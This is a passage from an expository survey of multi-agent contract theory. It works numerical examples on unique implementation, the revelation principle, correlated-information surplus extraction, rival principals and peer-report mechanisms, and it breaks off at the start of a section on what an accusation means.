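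In the example, the principal might draw a random number between 1 and 1,000, give it to one agent chosen by a coin toss, and give the next number up to the other. Each agent sees only her own number. An agent with the number 1 gets a bonus slightly above 3.33, and an agent with any other number gets a bonus slightly above 2.86.

- An agent with the number 1 works whatever her colleague does.
- An agent with the number 2 thinks it equally likely that her colleague has 1 or 3. The colleague therefore works with a probability of at least one half, and her own effort raises the chance of high output by at least 0.35 on average. Since $0.35\times 2.86$ is about 1, she works.
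- An agent with the number 3 can now reason in the same way about a colleague with the number 2, and so on up to the last number.

In almost every draw both agents get 2.86, and expected pay is about 5.14, slightly below the 5.25 of the unequal contract. But the arrangement is fragile. If the agents compare their offers and find that both have 2.86, each knows that the other would shirk if she expected her colleague to, so "both shirk" is an equilibrium again. The arrangement also requires agents to follow a long chain of reasoning about what others think, and to trust that the principal really held the draw.

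A principal can also pay for better information. *Monitoring Teams* studies agents who each work on a separate task. In its setting, more monitoring lowers the cost of making effort the only equilibrium, but it has no value if effort need only be one equilibrium among several. Another way to remove the bad equilibrium is to let the agents report on one another.

### When the principal can see the actions but cannot pay everyone

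Several equilibria can arise even when the principal can see each agent's action and pay for it directly. According to *Contracting against Non-contractible Outsider* (Li, 2025), Ilya Segal showed in 2003 that this happens when the agents' actions are complements, and that the principal responds by inducing less activity than it otherwise would.

Suppose a landlord wants two shops to move into an empty arcade. A shop that moves in alone loses 3, while shops that move in together lose 1 each. If the landlord offers each shop 1, both moving in is an equilibrium, but so is both staying out, because a shop that moved in alone would still lose 2. The landlord can guarantee that both move in by offering slightly more than 3 to one shop and slightly more than 1 to the other, which raises the total payment from 2 to about 4. The structure is the same as Winter's, although the landlord here observes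 everything.

Li asks what happens when the principal can pay only one of the parties, the agent, and not the other, the outsider. For example, a government can subsidize a domestic firm but not its foreign competitor, and a platform can sign contracts with its major content producers but not with every small one. The contract bases payments only on the agent's action. The agent and the outsider then act at the same time, each guessing what the other will do.

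When only one party is under contract, even competition can produce several equilibria. Suppose the price of a good is 12 minus total output and production costs nothing. Without a subsidy, a domestic firm and a foreign firm each produce 4. The government wants the domestic firm to produce 6, and the foreign firm's best reply to that is 3. If the foreign firm produces 3, the domestic firm earns 18 from producing 6 and 20 from producing 4, so a subsidy of 2 for producing 6 makes the desired outcome an equilibrium. But if the foreign firm expects the domestic firm to produce 4, it also produces 4, and the domestic firm then earns 12 from producing 6 and 16 from producing 4. The subsidy doesn't cover that difference, so the old outcome is still an equilibrium.

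The government could raise the subsidy above 4, but it can do better by also offering money for an output it never expects to see. It could pay slightly more than 1 if the domestic firm produces 5, and slightly more than 3.5 if the firm produces 6.

1. If the foreign firm expects a domestic output of 4 and therefore produces 4, the domestic firm does better by producing 5. An output of 4 can no longer be an equilibrium.
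2. The foreign firm must therefore expect at least 5, and so produces at most 3.5.
3. At a foreign output of 3.5 or less, the domestic firm prefers 6 to 5.

Only the desired outcome is left. With ever finer steps, the total subsidy can fall towards 3, which is 1 more than the subsidy that works if everyone already expects the desired outcome. Li calls such an extra payment a strategic rent. He proves that the best contract for guaranteeing an outcome has this general form, with intermediate offers that gradually shift the agent's expectations. He suggests this is one reason industrial subsidies have such complicated rules.

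In Li's model, the problem arises when the agent and the outsider each encourage the other or each discourage the other. It need not arise when their influences run in opposite directions, as when a polluting firm's production provokes boycotts and boycotts discourage production. Li also finds that, because of strategic rents, a principal who wants a guarantee always settles for an outcome at which the agent's own incentives are weaker, which in the trade example means less domestic output. The paper is a preliminary draft, and its main results require that the outsider's decisions can be ranked by how strongly they encourage the agent to act.

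### A contract that runs over time

With two agents and two actions each, one can find every equilibrium by checking the four combinations and any mixtures of them. This becomes impossible when many agents adjust their efforts from moment to moment. *A Note on the Multi-Agent Contracts in Continuous Time* (Luo and Saigal, 2017) extends Yuliy Sannikov's 2008 method for one agent to several agents, reducing a long contract to a sequence of one-moment games.

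1. **Output.** Agent $i$'s output $X_i$ accumulates according to

$$dX_i=f_i(a)\,dt+\sigma_i\,dB .$$

The first term, the drift, is the part of output growth that effort determines. It depends on every agent's effort, $a=(a_1,\dots,a_n)$, so an agent can help or hinder a colleague. The second term is noise, which may be correlated across agents. The principal sees output but not effort, and so cannot tell low effort from bad luck.

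2. **Continuation value.** At every moment the contract pays the agent $c_i$, and at the end it may pay a final sum. Write $u_i(a,c_i)$ for what she currently enjoys from her pay after the burden of her effort. Her continuation value $W_i$ is the discounted amount she can expect from now until the contract ends. It works like a debt that the principal owes her. The debt grows with interest at the discount rate $r$ and shrinks as the principal pays it off.

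3. **Pay sensitivity.** The principal also adjusts this debt when output surprises it:

$$dW_i=r(W_i-u_i)\,dt+rY_i\,\sigma_i\,dB .$$

The sensitivity $Y_i$ measures how much the agent's future prospects improve when output is better than expected. In the small example, the bonus plays the same role.

4. **The best reply.** An agent who slackens for a moment saves effort now but lowers her output and so her continuation value. At each moment she therefore chooses the effort that maximizes

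$$Y_i f_i(a)+u_i(a,c_i),$$

taking her colleagues' efforts as given. She doesn't need to plan her whole future strategy, because a contract that makes every momentary deviation unprofitable also makes longer ones unprofitable.

5. **The equilibrium.** The contract can implement a path of efforts if, at every moment, each agent's effort is a best reply to the others'. The principal then chooses payments and sensitivities to maximize its own payoff, keeping track of the agents' continuation values instead of their entire history.

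The last step needs an equilibrium to exist at each moment. Luo and Saigal use Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to prove that one does. In an equilibrium, each agent's effort is a best reply to the others' efforts, so replacing every effort with a best reply can leave the list of efforts unchanged. The theorem guarantees that such a list exists if efforts lie in a closed, bounded and convex set, if each agent's best replies form a non-empty convex set, and if those replies do not jump when colleagues' efforts change slightly. To get these properties, Luo and Saigal assume that returns to effort diminish, that utility is concave, and that extreme effort becomes unbearable.

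This result shows that an equilibrium exists for any payments and sensitivities the principal sets within a certain range, but it doesn't rule out a second equilibrium. The journal version, *Dynamic Multiagent Incentive Contracts* (Luo and Saigal, 2020), therefore adds a condition for uniqueness. Luo and Saigal thought it improbable that a principal could get agents to coordinate on the best of several equilibria. They also had a computational reason. Their algorithm fixes a contract, finds the agents' equilibrium, computes the principal's payoff and then improves the contract. With several equilibria, the principal would have to find and compare all of them at every step. Luo and Saigal used the method to design joint incentives for the spread of electric vehicles and charging stations.

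### How much may one agent's effort affect another's?

The uniqueness condition is that an agent's own effort must affect her marginal gain from further effort more than all her colleagues' efforts do together. In a simple case with two agents, agent $i$ maximizes

$$y_i a_i-\tfrac12a_i^2+\theta a_i a_j ,$$

where $y_i$ is her pay sensitivity and $\theta$ measures how much her colleague's effort makes her own more or less worthwhile. Her best reply is

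$$a_i=y_i+\theta a_j .$$

One more unit of her own effort lowers her marginal gain by 1, and one more unit of her colleague's changes it by $\theta$. The condition therefore requires $\theta$ to lie between −1 and 1.

To see why this gives a single equilibrium, suppose there were two, with agent 2's effort differing between them by $D$. Agent 1's effort would then differ by at most $|\theta|D$, and agent 2's in turn by at most $\theta^2D$. This is smaller than $D$ unless $D$ is zero, so $D$ must be zero and the two equilibria are the same. If both sensitivities are 1, each agent's equilibrium effort is 2 when $\theta=0.5$ and 2/3 when $\theta=-0.5$.

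Outside this range, an equilibrium may not exist, or there may be more than one. At $\theta=1$, each agent wants to work exactly one unit more than the other, and no finite pair of efforts satisfies both. At $\theta=-1$, any two efforts that add up to 1 form an equilibrium. At $\theta=-2$, if effort cannot be negative, there are three equilibria: agent 1 works at 1 and agent 2 does nothing, the reverse, or both work at 1/3. When there are several equilibria, the principal cannot be sure of getting the one it wants.

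The condition is harder to meet in larger teams. With eleven agents who all influence one another equally, each colleague's $\theta$ must be below 0.1 in absolute value. The condition therefore fits a sales force in separate territories better than a surgical team.

It also fails in the small example. Suppose the agents could choose any effort from 0 to 1 instead of only working or shirking, with a probability of high output of

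$$0.2+0.3(a_1+a_2)+0.1a_1a_2$$

and a cost equal to the effort. These formulas give the original numbers when each effort is 0 or 1. An agent's marginal gain no longer depends on her own effort at all, but it does depend on her colleague's, so the condition fails at every positive bonus. Winter's unequal bonuses nevertheless leave only one equilibrium, which shows that the condition is sufficient but not necessary. Luo and Saigal identify workplaces where the principal doesn't have to worry about a second equilibrium. Where agents depend heavily on each other, it still has to pay to remove one.

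### What the existence results assume

Some models avoid the problem by assuming that the agents will choose a good equilibrium. Elie and Possamaï, whose linear contract charges agents for being ahead, say that a unique equilibrium "is more the exception than the rule". They therefore assume that the agents have agreed on a rule for choosing among equilibria, such as taking the one with the highest total utility. If the agents are indifferent, they choose the one the principal likes best. In the small example with a bonus of 2.5, agents following this rule choose "both work", which gives them 2.5 in total instead of 1. The principal then has no reason to pay the extra 0.75 to be certain that both work. But this large saving depends on the assumed agreement, and the agents have no strong reason to believe each other's promises.

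They also assume that the one-moment game has an equilibrium. They argue that a principal would never offer a contract without one, because it couldn't predict how hard the agents would work. This is a reasonable description of a cautious principal, but it doesn't tell the principal which contracts have an equilibrium. Luo and Saigal wanted to fill this gap.

*Moral hazard in welfare economics* (Mastrolia, 2017) gives conditions under which the equation for the agents' equilibrium payoffs has a proper solution. It also considers a planner, such as a government or a mediator inside the firm, who imposes efforts that are Pareto optimal for the agents, meaning that no other efforts would make one agent better off without harming another. The principal sometimes gains from this. In the small example, a planner who maximized the agents' total payoff would make both work at any bonus above 1.43,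 because $1.8b-2$ then exceeds $0.4b$. Expected pay would fall from 4.5 to about 2.57. But the planner must observe effort to impose it, and a principal with the same information could pay for effort directly, at a cost of 2.

Even if every contract has an equilibrium, there may be no best contract. The unequal bonuses above are a simple case, since the principal can always reduce them slightly further. Proving that a best contract exists is much harder in continuous time, and even Sannikov's original proof for one agent had gaps. Hernández-Santibáñez (2022), in *Principal-Multiagents problem under equivalent changes of measure*, proved under some further assumptions that an optimal contract exists when the principal is risk-neutral and each agent has a standard exponential utility function. His model also allows output to jump, as it might after an accident.

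He too assumes that the agents' game at each moment has exactly one solution. This is easy to satisfy when each agent's best effort doesn't depend on what the others do, but then the agents hardly interact. When their best efforts do depend on each other, the assumption has to be checked, and a condition like Luo and Saigal's is one way to do that.

Luo and Saigal use small payoff tables to show that linking two agents' rewards can produce one equilibrium, two, or none. This overstates the danger, because the last case arises only in pure strategies, where agents don't randomize. John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has an equilibrium once players may randomize. For instance, if one agent gains when their outputs match and the other gains when they differ, there is an equilibrium in which each chooses by tossing a coin. Such an equilibrium helps the principal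 little, since the combination it wants then comes up only one time in four.

The 2017 version relies on a more serious assumption. Each agent's preferences are private and the principal learns only the outputs, so it is unclear how anyone could calculate the equilibrium. Luo and Saigal therefore assume a neutral "messenger" who knows the agents' actions, pay and preferences. The messenger convinces the agents that the proposed efforts are an equilibrium and tells the principal what those efforts are.

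On the more charitable reading, the messenger only calculates what the agents will do and never sees whether they do it. If it observed their actions and reported them, the principal could base pay on effort and there would be no moral hazard. But even a messenger that only calculates has to know how burdensome effort is for each agent and how each one's work affects the others. The agents are the ones who know this, and they may gain by misstating it.

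## Why can the principal look only at contracts under which honesty is an equilibrium?

A principal that doesn't know how burdensome the work is can ask the agents in many ways. It can invite budgets and then cut them, hold an auction, or let the agents negotiate and then act on whatever they agree. Myerson (1982), in *Optimal coordination mechanisms in generalized principal-agent problems*, proved that the principal can ignore nearly all of these methods. If it can reach an outcome in an equilibrium of some contract, it can also reach that outcome by asking each agent what she knows and telling her what to do, under terms that give her no reason to lie or disobey.

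This result is the revelation principle. Several economists had found versions of it in the 1970s for narrower problems. According to Sugaya and Wolitzky's *The Revelation Principle in Multistage Games* (2021), it reached its most general form in Myerson's article, which covers agents who have both private information and hidden actions.

### Honesty and obedience

An agent's type is everything relevant that she privately knows, such as her cost of effort. In a direct mechanism, the agents communicate only with a mediator, which can be the principal or a computer that follows the principal's instructions.

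1. Each agent secretly reports a type to the mediator.
2. The mediator applies a rule that everyone knows in advance. It fixes the principal's own decision, for example a schedule of bonuses, and secretly recommends an action to each agent.
3. Each agent chooses an action, which nobody else sees.

An honest agent reports her true type, and an obedient one does what the mediator recommends. The mechanism is incentive-compatible if being honest and obedient is each agent's best reply when all the others are honest and obedient. Let $\pi(d\mid t)$ be the probability that the mediator selects the list of decisions and recommendations $d$ after the reports $t$. Let $p(t_{-i}\mid t_i)$ be the probability that agent $i$, knowing her own type $t_i$, assigns to the others' types being $t_{-i}$. In a single-principal version of the notation that Forges, Koessler and Salamanca (2024) use in *Interacting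 mechanisms*, the condition is

$$\sum_{t_{-i}}p(t_{-i}\mid t_i)\sum_d \pi(d\mid t)\,u_i(d,t)\;\ge\;\sum_{t_{-i}}p(t_{-i}\mid t_i)\sum_d \pi(d\mid t_{-i},r_i)\,u_i\big(d_{-i},\delta_i(d_i),t\big).$$

The left side is agent $i$'s expected utility from being honest and obedient. The right side is her expected utility if she reports $r_i$, which may be false, and follows a plan $\delta_i$ that fixes what she will do after each recommendation. The inequality must hold for every agent, true type, report and plan, so no agent can gain by lying, disobeying, or doing both.

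Suppose a salesperson knows whether her territory is rich or poor. In a rich territory, working costs her 1, and she makes a sale with probability 0.9 if she works and 0.5 if she shirks. The principal offers her a bonus of 3 per sale if she reports a rich territory, and a salary of 0.8 plus a bonus of 2 per sale if she reports a poor one. The mediator recommends work whichever she reports. If her territory is rich, she can expect the following payoffs.

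| | Works | Shirks |
|---|---|---|
| Reports "rich" | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Reports "poor" | 1.6 | 1.8 |

The salesperson doesn't gain by lying alone or by shirking alone. But she does gain if she reports that her territory is poor, collects the salary and then shirks, because the smaller bonus is no longer worth working for.

The recommendations are secret because an agent who knows less about what her colleagues will do may be easier to persuade. Myerson illustrates this in *Bayesian equilibrium and incentive-compatibility* with a game adapted from Robert Aumann. Each of two agents either insists or gives way. If both give way, each gets 4. If only one insists, she gets 5 and the other gets 1. If both insist, they get nothing. Both giving way is not an equilibrium, since either agent would rather insist. They could publicly toss a coin to decide who insists, which gives each 3 on average.

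A mediator can do better by choosing with equal probability among three outcomes (both give way, only the first insists, or only the second insists) and privately telling each agent what to do. An agent told to give way knows that her colleague is equally likely to have heard either recommendation. Giving way and insisting are both worth 2.5 to her, so she is willing to obey. An agent told to insist knows that her colleague will give way, so she obeys too. Each gets 3.33 on average. If the recommendations were public, each agent would want to insist whenever the mediator recommended that both give way. Secret recommendations can also help a principal test its monitors.

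### Simulating any contract

The proof starts with any contract and any equilibrium of it. Each agent's equilibrium strategy determines what she says and does, given her type and what she has heard so far. The principal gives these strategies to the mediator, which uses them as follows.

1. The agents report their types to the mediator.
2. The mediator runs through the old contract by itself, sending the messages that each agent's strategy prescribes for the type she reported. *Hidden-Role Games* (2023), which proves a version of the principle for games with secret teams, describes this as running a simulated copy of each player.
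3. When a simulated agent chooses an action, the mediator recommends that action to the real one.

If everyone is honest and obedient, the new contract produces the same outcome as the old one. Suppose an agent could gain under the new contract by reporting a false type and then departing from the recommendation. Under the old contract, she could have sent the messages that the false type would have sent, worked out which action that type would have taken, and departed from it in the same way. She would have known at least as much, because she would have heard every message instead of a single recommendation. But the old strategies formed an equilibrium, so she could not have gained by doing this, and therefore she cannot gain under the new contract either.

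Under the new contract in the proof, agents report truthfully, but the principal still pays them what they used to earn by lying. If agents with low costs used to claim high costs and receive 2, the new contract pays 2 to an agent who admits to low costs. The principal benefits because it can now search for the best contract within a manageable set.

When the types, actions and principal's options are finite, this search is a linear programme, meaning that it maximizes a weighted sum subject to constraints that are also weighted sums. Suppose two agents each have two types and two actions, and the principal chooses among three bonus schedules. The unknowns are the probabilities $\pi(d\mid t)$, one for each of 12 lists $d$ after each of four pairs of reports, or 48 in all. For a given false report and plan, both sides of the incentive constraint are weighted sums of these unknowns with known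 weights, and so is the principal's average payoff. Each type of each agent has seven possible deviations, which makes 28 incentive constraints.

Such a programme always has a solution, whereas there may be no cheapest contract that makes effort the only equilibrium. *Generalized Principal-Agency* (Gan, Han and colleagues, 2024) extends the single-agent case to principals whose options, such as payments, vary continuously. It gives an efficient algorithm, although an exact optimum may not exist in this setting.

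Myerson's agents report before they act, but an agent can report on a colleague's effort only after observing it. Françoise Forges extended the revelation principle to games with several stages in 1986, using Nash equilibrium. Sugaya and Wolitzky found that it can fail under sequential equilibrium, a stricter concept that also requires sensible behaviour after events that should never happen in equilibrium. The mediator may then need an extra message, such as a promise to ignore an agent's next report, which makes the agent willing to admit a mistake. But the principal can still determine which outcomes are possible from direct mechanisms alone, as long as it excludes actions that no reasonable belief could justify.

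### Checking one report against another

Inducing honesty costs the principal less when agents know something about each other. Suppose two agents each see one of two equally likely states, and their states agree with probability 0.8. The principal adds a side bet to each contract that pays the agent 1 if the two reports match and costs the agent 4 if they don't. If both are honest, each earns $0.8\times1-0.2\times4=0$ from the bet on average. If one lies while the other is honest, the reports match only when the states differ, so the liar earns $0.2\times1-0.8\times4=-3$ on average. If lying would otherwise gain an agent $g$, the principal can offset that gain by multiplying the stakes by $g/3$.

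For example, suppose each agent's task is either easy, at a cost of 1, or hard, at a cost of 2. The principal wants every task done, and it can see whether an agent does her task but not what it costs her. If it paid the reported cost, every agent would report a hard task and get 2, although the average cost is 1.5.

Only an agent with an easy task gains by lying, and she gains 1. The principal therefore needs just a third of the original bet and can apply it only to agents who report a hard task. An agent who reports an easy task gets 1. An agent who reports a hard task gets 2.33 if her colleague also reports a hard task and 0.67 if her colleague reports an easy one. If her colleague is honest, she gets 2 on average when her task really is hard. When it is easy, she gets 1 on average by lying, the same as she would get by telling the truth. The principal now pays 1.5 on average, which is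 what it would pay if it could see the costs itself.

If the states agree with probability $q$, an honest agent breaks even when a match pays 1 and a mismatch costs $q/(1-q)$. A lone liar then loses $(2q-1)/(1-q)$. The principal needs the following stakes to outweigh a gain of 1 from lying.

| Probability that the states agree | Gain from a match | Loss from a mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.33 | 1.33 |
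| 0.6 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.51 | 24.5 | 25.5 |
| 0.501 | 249.5 | 250.5 |

The stakes grow without limit as $q$ approaches one half, but the bet still costs the principal nothing on average. At $q = 1/2$, one agent's state gives no information about the other's, so the bet no longer works.

*Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions* (Cremer and McLean, 1988) developed this idea for auctions in which bidders know something about one another that the seller doesn't. By offering suitable bets, the seller can earn as much on average as if it knew what every bidder was willing to pay. The main condition, which *Uncertainty and Robustness of Surplus Extraction* (2018) calls convex independence, is that no type's beliefs about the other bidders are a weighted average of other types' beliefs.

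For example, suppose agents with a medium task think their colleague's task is equally likely to be easy or hard, and this belief lies halfway between the beliefs of the other two types. If a bet on the colleague's report is fair to agents with a medium task, one of the other types expects to gain whatever the other expects to lose. At least one of those types can therefore claim a medium task without expecting to lose on the bet.

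Convex independence almost always holds when there are finitely many types, so private information should almost never be worth anything to the people who have it. As Glover recounts, Crémer and McLean thought this contrary to intuition and informal evidence. The bet works only because an agent's belief about her colleague reveals her own costs. If an agent with an easy task and one with a hard task could hold the same belief, no bet on the colleague's report could separate them. In *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design*, Heifetz and Neeman (2006) showed that full extraction becomes the exception if the set of possible situations contains all mixtures of its members and at least one situation of this kind.

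### Limited liability and risk aversion

Even where beliefs reveal costs, the principal may not be able to impose the bet. *Extraction of the Surplus in Standard Auctions* (Amarante, 2003) credits Jacques Robert with showing that full extraction fails if agents have limited liability or are risk-averse.

In the example, the lowest payment is 0.67 when the states agree with probability 0.8, and it falls to 0 when that probability is two thirds. Below two thirds, a principal who cannot impose fines has to leave the agents some rent. At 0.6, it must pay 3.33 for matching reports of a hard task to cover the cost of 2 on average. An agent who falsely reports a hard task then expects 1.33, so the principal has to pay 1.33 to agents who report an easy one. As the correlation approaches zero, this payment rises to 2, and the principal gains nothing by asking the agents. Under limited liability, a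 weak correlation therefore helps the principal little, which is far more plausible than the result under unlimited liability.

Glover considers a tighter limit, under which the principal must always cover the cost an agent reports. The principal then cannot punish a mismatch through pay, but in the example it can cancel an agent's task when she reports that it is hard and her colleague reports an easy one. If the colleague is honest, an agent who lies about an easy task keeps it only one time in five, so her rent falls from 1 to 0.2. But the principal sometimes cancels a hard task that is worth doing. With these numbers, this policy is best if a finished task is worth between 2.25 and 6. Above 6, the principal should pay everyone 2, and below 2.25, it should accept only easy tasks.

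Risk aversion limits the stakes even if agents can pay large fines. The standard deviation of the bet is 0.67 when the states agree with probability 0.8, and 25 when they agree with probability 0.51. A risk-averse agent with a hard task would demand compensation for that risk, and if the correlation is weak, the compensation would soon exceed the rent that the bet was meant to save.

### The equilibrium the agents may prefer

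The calculations so far assume that the colleague is honest. If both agents always report the opposite of what they see, their reports still match with probability 0.8, and each earns 0 on average from the original bet. An agent who switches to honesty on her own earns −3 on average, so lying is also an equilibrium. Larger stakes don't change this, because each pair of reports is as likely when both agents lie as when both are honest.

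In the example with easy and hard tasks, if both agents always report a hard task, their reports always match and each gets 2.33. An agent who admits to an easy task gets only 1, so always reporting a hard task is also an equilibrium. Both agents prefer it to honesty, and the principal pays more than the 2 it would have paid without asking for reports.

Joel Demski and David Sappington found this problem in *Optimal incentive contracts with multiple agents* (1984). In their model, two risk-averse managers have correlated private costs. Under the optimal contract, a manager who claims high costs gets less if the other reports low costs, while a manager who reports low costs gets the same whatever the other reports. Glover explains that the contract has a second equilibrium, in which both managers always produce the amount meant for a high-cost manager and both are better off.

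Their remedy is to make honesty a dominant strategy for one manager, so that it is best whatever the other does. The other manager can then expect the first to be honest, so the second contract only has to make honesty the best response to honesty. Winter's unequal bonuses work the same way.

With risk-neutral agents, the remedy costs the principal almost nothing. In the example, the principal can pay each agent 2.33 if her colleague reports a hard task and 0.67 if her colleague reports an easy one, regardless of her own report. If her colleague is honest, this covers her cost on average in either state. Since her own report doesn't affect her pay, she is indifferent between lying and telling the truth.

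Glover adds a small adjustment that makes honesty strictly better, whatever an agent's colleague reports. An agent who reports a hard task does 1% less of it and is paid 0.015 less. This saves her 0.02 in effort if the task is hard but only 0.01 if it is easy, so she gains by reporting "hard" only when it is true. The adjustment works because the same reduction in work saves an honest agent and a liar different amounts of effort. No bet on the reports alone can create this difference.

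Making honesty a dominant strategy costs more when agents are risk-averse. An agent with an easy task was previously paid 1 for certain, but now her pay depends on her colleague's report. The principal must compensate her for this risk or pay her enough to make a false report unattractive in every case.

Whitmeyer (2026), in *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle*, calls the revelation principle "a principle of optimism". He proves that a principal can always restrict itself to direct mechanisms only if it judges each contract by its best equilibrium. A principal who worries about other equilibria may do better by allowing an extra message. In one of his examples, two agents can coordinate on either honesty or lying. Whitmeyer adds a third message that is always better for an agent than lying. Once both agents have ruled out lying, honesty is better than the third message, so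 honesty is the only equilibrium. No direct mechanism can guarantee the same outcome in this example.

Whitmeyer also shows how to remove dishonest equilibria with side payments when the agents' types are independent. Suppose each of two tasks is equally likely to be easy or hard. A report of "hard" scores +1/2 and a report of "easy" scores −1/2, and the second agent pays the first a large sum multiplied by the product of their scores. If one agent is honest, her score averages zero, so the side payment also averages zero whatever the other agent reports. But if both always report a hard task, the second agent pays every time and would gain by reporting an easy one. With unlimited payments, this idea can make honesty the only equilibrium at almost no cost to the principal. Whitmeyer's proof doesn't cover correlated types, the case in which cross-checking is useful.

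The principal must also keep its promises. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare call commitment the key to the revelation principle, which fails if the parties can renegotiate. When the principal promises 1.33 to an agent who admits her task is easy, it learns that she would have worked for 1. If it could then cut her pay, she would not have admitted that the task was easy.

### Rival principals

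The revelation principle gives a single principal a well-defined problem to solve. If several principals each have their own agents, one principal's contract can affect whether another's agents are honest. Myerson gave an example in which this leaves the principals without any equilibrium. *Interacting Principal-Agent Games* (Roberson, 2026) describes the example in detail.

Two teams each have a principal and one member, who is equally likely to be either of two types. After hearing the member's report, the principal can choose a decision tailored to the reported type or a safe one. The principal gets 6 if the decision suits the member's true type, 5 if it is safe, and 0 if it suits the wrong type. A member gets 1 from a decision that suits her type and 0 from the safe one. If she lies and gets a decision tailored to the other type, she gets 1 or 2, depending on what the rival principal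 chooses. Member 1 gets 2 when principal 2 tailors its decision, and member 2 gets 2 when principal 1 chooses the safe one.

1. If principal 2 always plays safe, member 1 gains nothing by lying, so principal 1 tailors its decisions and gets 6.
2. Member 2 then gains nothing by lying either, so principal 2 also tailors its decisions.
3. Now member 1 gains by lying. Principal 1 can no longer get honest reports if it tailors its decisions, so it plays safe.
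4. This gives member 2 a reason to lie, so principal 2 plays safe as well, and the cycle starts again.

Randomizing doesn't help, because even the smallest chance that principal 2 tailors its decision makes member 1 lie. Myerson therefore proposed a weaker concept, the quasi-equilibrium. Agents are still exactly honest, but a principal may pass up a profitable contract if a tiny change in its rival's contract would make its own agents lie. A quasi-equilibrium always exists when there are finitely many types and decisions. In the example, it is a quasi-equilibrium for both principals to play safe.

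Roberson instead relaxes the honesty requirement slightly. He proves that, under broad conditions, an equilibrium exists if the principals may use any contract under which an agent could gain at most a small amount $\varepsilon$ on average by deviating. With $\varepsilon=0.05$ in the example, principal 1 tailors its decision half the time and principal 2 one time in ten. This compromise seems reasonable, since few people would devise an elaborate lie for a negligible gain. Roberson also proves that an exact equilibrium exists for a class of contests between one-member teams, in which small changes in a rival's contract do not suddenly change which contracts keep agents honest.

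Each of Myerson's rival principals also assumes that its agents will respond to a new contract in the way the principal likes best. Forges and colleagues drop this assumption and let agents respond in any way that is rational for them. Myerson's example then does have an equilibrium, because a principal may hesitate to change its contract if its agents might respond by lying. Forges and colleagues leave open whether an equilibrium always exists.

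When several principals share the same agents, the revelation principle can fail, because an agent also knows what the other principals have offered her. Attar, Campioni and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping the Agents in the Dark*, found that a principal in this setting can protect itself better against its competitors by telling different agents different things about how its own contract works.

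## How can agents' reports about one another deter shirking and lying?

Suppose two agents see each other's effort, at no cost and without error, while the principal sees only their output. Ma proved that some contract then makes the first best the only perfect equilibrium, so the principal can do as well as if it had watched the agents itself. An equilibrium is perfect if each agent's plan remains best for her at every later point, including points the agents never reach. This rules out empty threats, such as threatening to accuse a colleague when the accuser would lose money by it.

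Ma's result is weaker when agents cannot see each other's actions. The principal can then achieve only the second best, but it can start from the optimal pay rules and build a multi-stage mechanism that removes the unwanted equilibria those rules allow. In the small example with one joint output, the principal keeps 7 on average in the first best and 4.5 when it pays the cheapest bonuses that make "both work" an equilibrium. Reports from agents who can see each other are therefore worth up to 2.5 to the principal.

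### Safe pay for praise and a bet for an accusation

*Unraveling in a repeated moral hazard model with multiple agents* (Chandrasekher, 2015) presents a simpler relative of Ma's contract for agents who see each other's effort. After the agents choose their efforts, but before output appears, each either praises or accuses the other. If both praise, each gets a safe wage that just covers the cost of effort. If only one accuses, the accuser gets the safe wage plus a bet that wins money if output is low and loses money if it is high. An accused agent loses the safe wage, but does slightly better if he has accused his colleague too.

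In the small example, let the safe wage be 1.02, and let the bet lose 1 on high output and win 3 on low output. An agent's pay is then as follows.

| | Colleague praises her | Colleague accuses her |
|---|---|---|
| She praises her colleague | 1.02 | 0 |
| She accuses her colleague | 0.02 if output is high, 4.02 if it is low | 0.01 |

In Chandrasekher's version, an agent who praises her accuser pays a tiny fine. The amounts in the right-hand column are slightly higher, so no payment falls below the limited-liability bound of 0.

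The average value of the bet depends on how many agents worked:

- $0.9\times(-1)+0.1\times3=-0.6$ if both worked,
- $0.5\times(-1)+0.5\times3=1$ if one worked,
- $0.2\times(-1)+0.8\times3=2.2$ if neither worked.

An agent who has received praise therefore gains by making an accusation only if somebody shirked. If the agent loses 1 on high output, any prize between 1 and 9 for low output would work. A smaller prize would not reward an accusation when one agent shirked, and a larger one would reward it even when both worked.

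### Checking each deviation

Let agent 1 report first and agent 2 report after hearing her. The last decision comes first in the analysis.

1. If agent 1 accuses agent 2, he accuses her in return, because this pays him 0.01 instead of 0.
2. If agent 1 praises agent 2 and both worked, he praises her and gets 1.02. An accusation would lower his average pay to 0.42.
3. If agent 1 praises agent 2 and at least one of them shirked, he accuses her, which raises his average pay from 1.02 to at least 2.02.
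4. Agent 1 can foresee all this. If both worked, praise earns her 1.02 and an accusation earns her 0.01, so she praises him. If anyone shirked, agent 2 will accuse her whatever she says, so she accuses him and gets 0.01 instead of 0.

The agents' efforts therefore determine their reports, and the reports determine their pay.

| Who worked | Reports | Pay to each agent | Worker's payoff | Shirker's payoff |
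|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Mutual praise | 1.02 | 0.02 | – |
| One | Mutual accusation | 0.01 | −0.99 | 0.01 |
| Neither | Mutual accusation | 0.01 | – | 0.01 |

"Both work, and each praises the other" is an equilibrium, because no deviation pays:

- **Shirking.** An agent who shirks while her colleague works gets 0.01 instead of 0.02.
- **False praise.** If one agent shirked and agent 1 praised agent 2, he would give up 1 on average by praising her too. Agent 1 would give up 0.01 by covering for agent 2, because he would accuse her anyway.
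- **False accusation.** If both worked, an accusation costs agent 2 an average of 0.6. It costs agent 1 even more, 1.01, because he retaliates.
- **Shirking and then accusing.** The bet seems to invite this. If agent 2 could shirk and still receive praise, he would collect 2.02 on average with no effort. But agent 1 saw him shirk and expects his accusation, so she doesn't praise him. If agent 1 shirks and accuses agent 2, he accuses her in return and she gets 0.01.

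Total pay under the peer-report contract is 2.04, compared with 4.5 under the cheapest equal bonuses, and the principal can bring it as close to 2 as it likes by narrowing the margins. Bonuses are expensive because output is poor evidence of effort, so an agent who shirks still has a fair chance of being paid. The peer-report contract uses output only to test accusations. Since nobody accuses anyone in equilibrium, pay doesn't depend on luck, and a risk-averse agent needs no compensation for risk.

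Agent 1 gains only 0.01 by accusing a shirking colleague, and she might well give that up to spare a friend. The principal can pay more than 0.01 for answering an accusation with another, but must then raise the safe wage by as much. Otherwise an agent would do better by shirking and joining in the mutual accusations. Raising this payment to 0.5 takes total pay to just over 3, still well below 4.5.

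The contract also relies on free and perfect observation, as Park and Song (2025) point out in *Non-Monitoring Monitoring in Teams*. It further relies on agents working together only once, because agents who expect to stay colleagues can reward each other for false praise.

### What an accusation means

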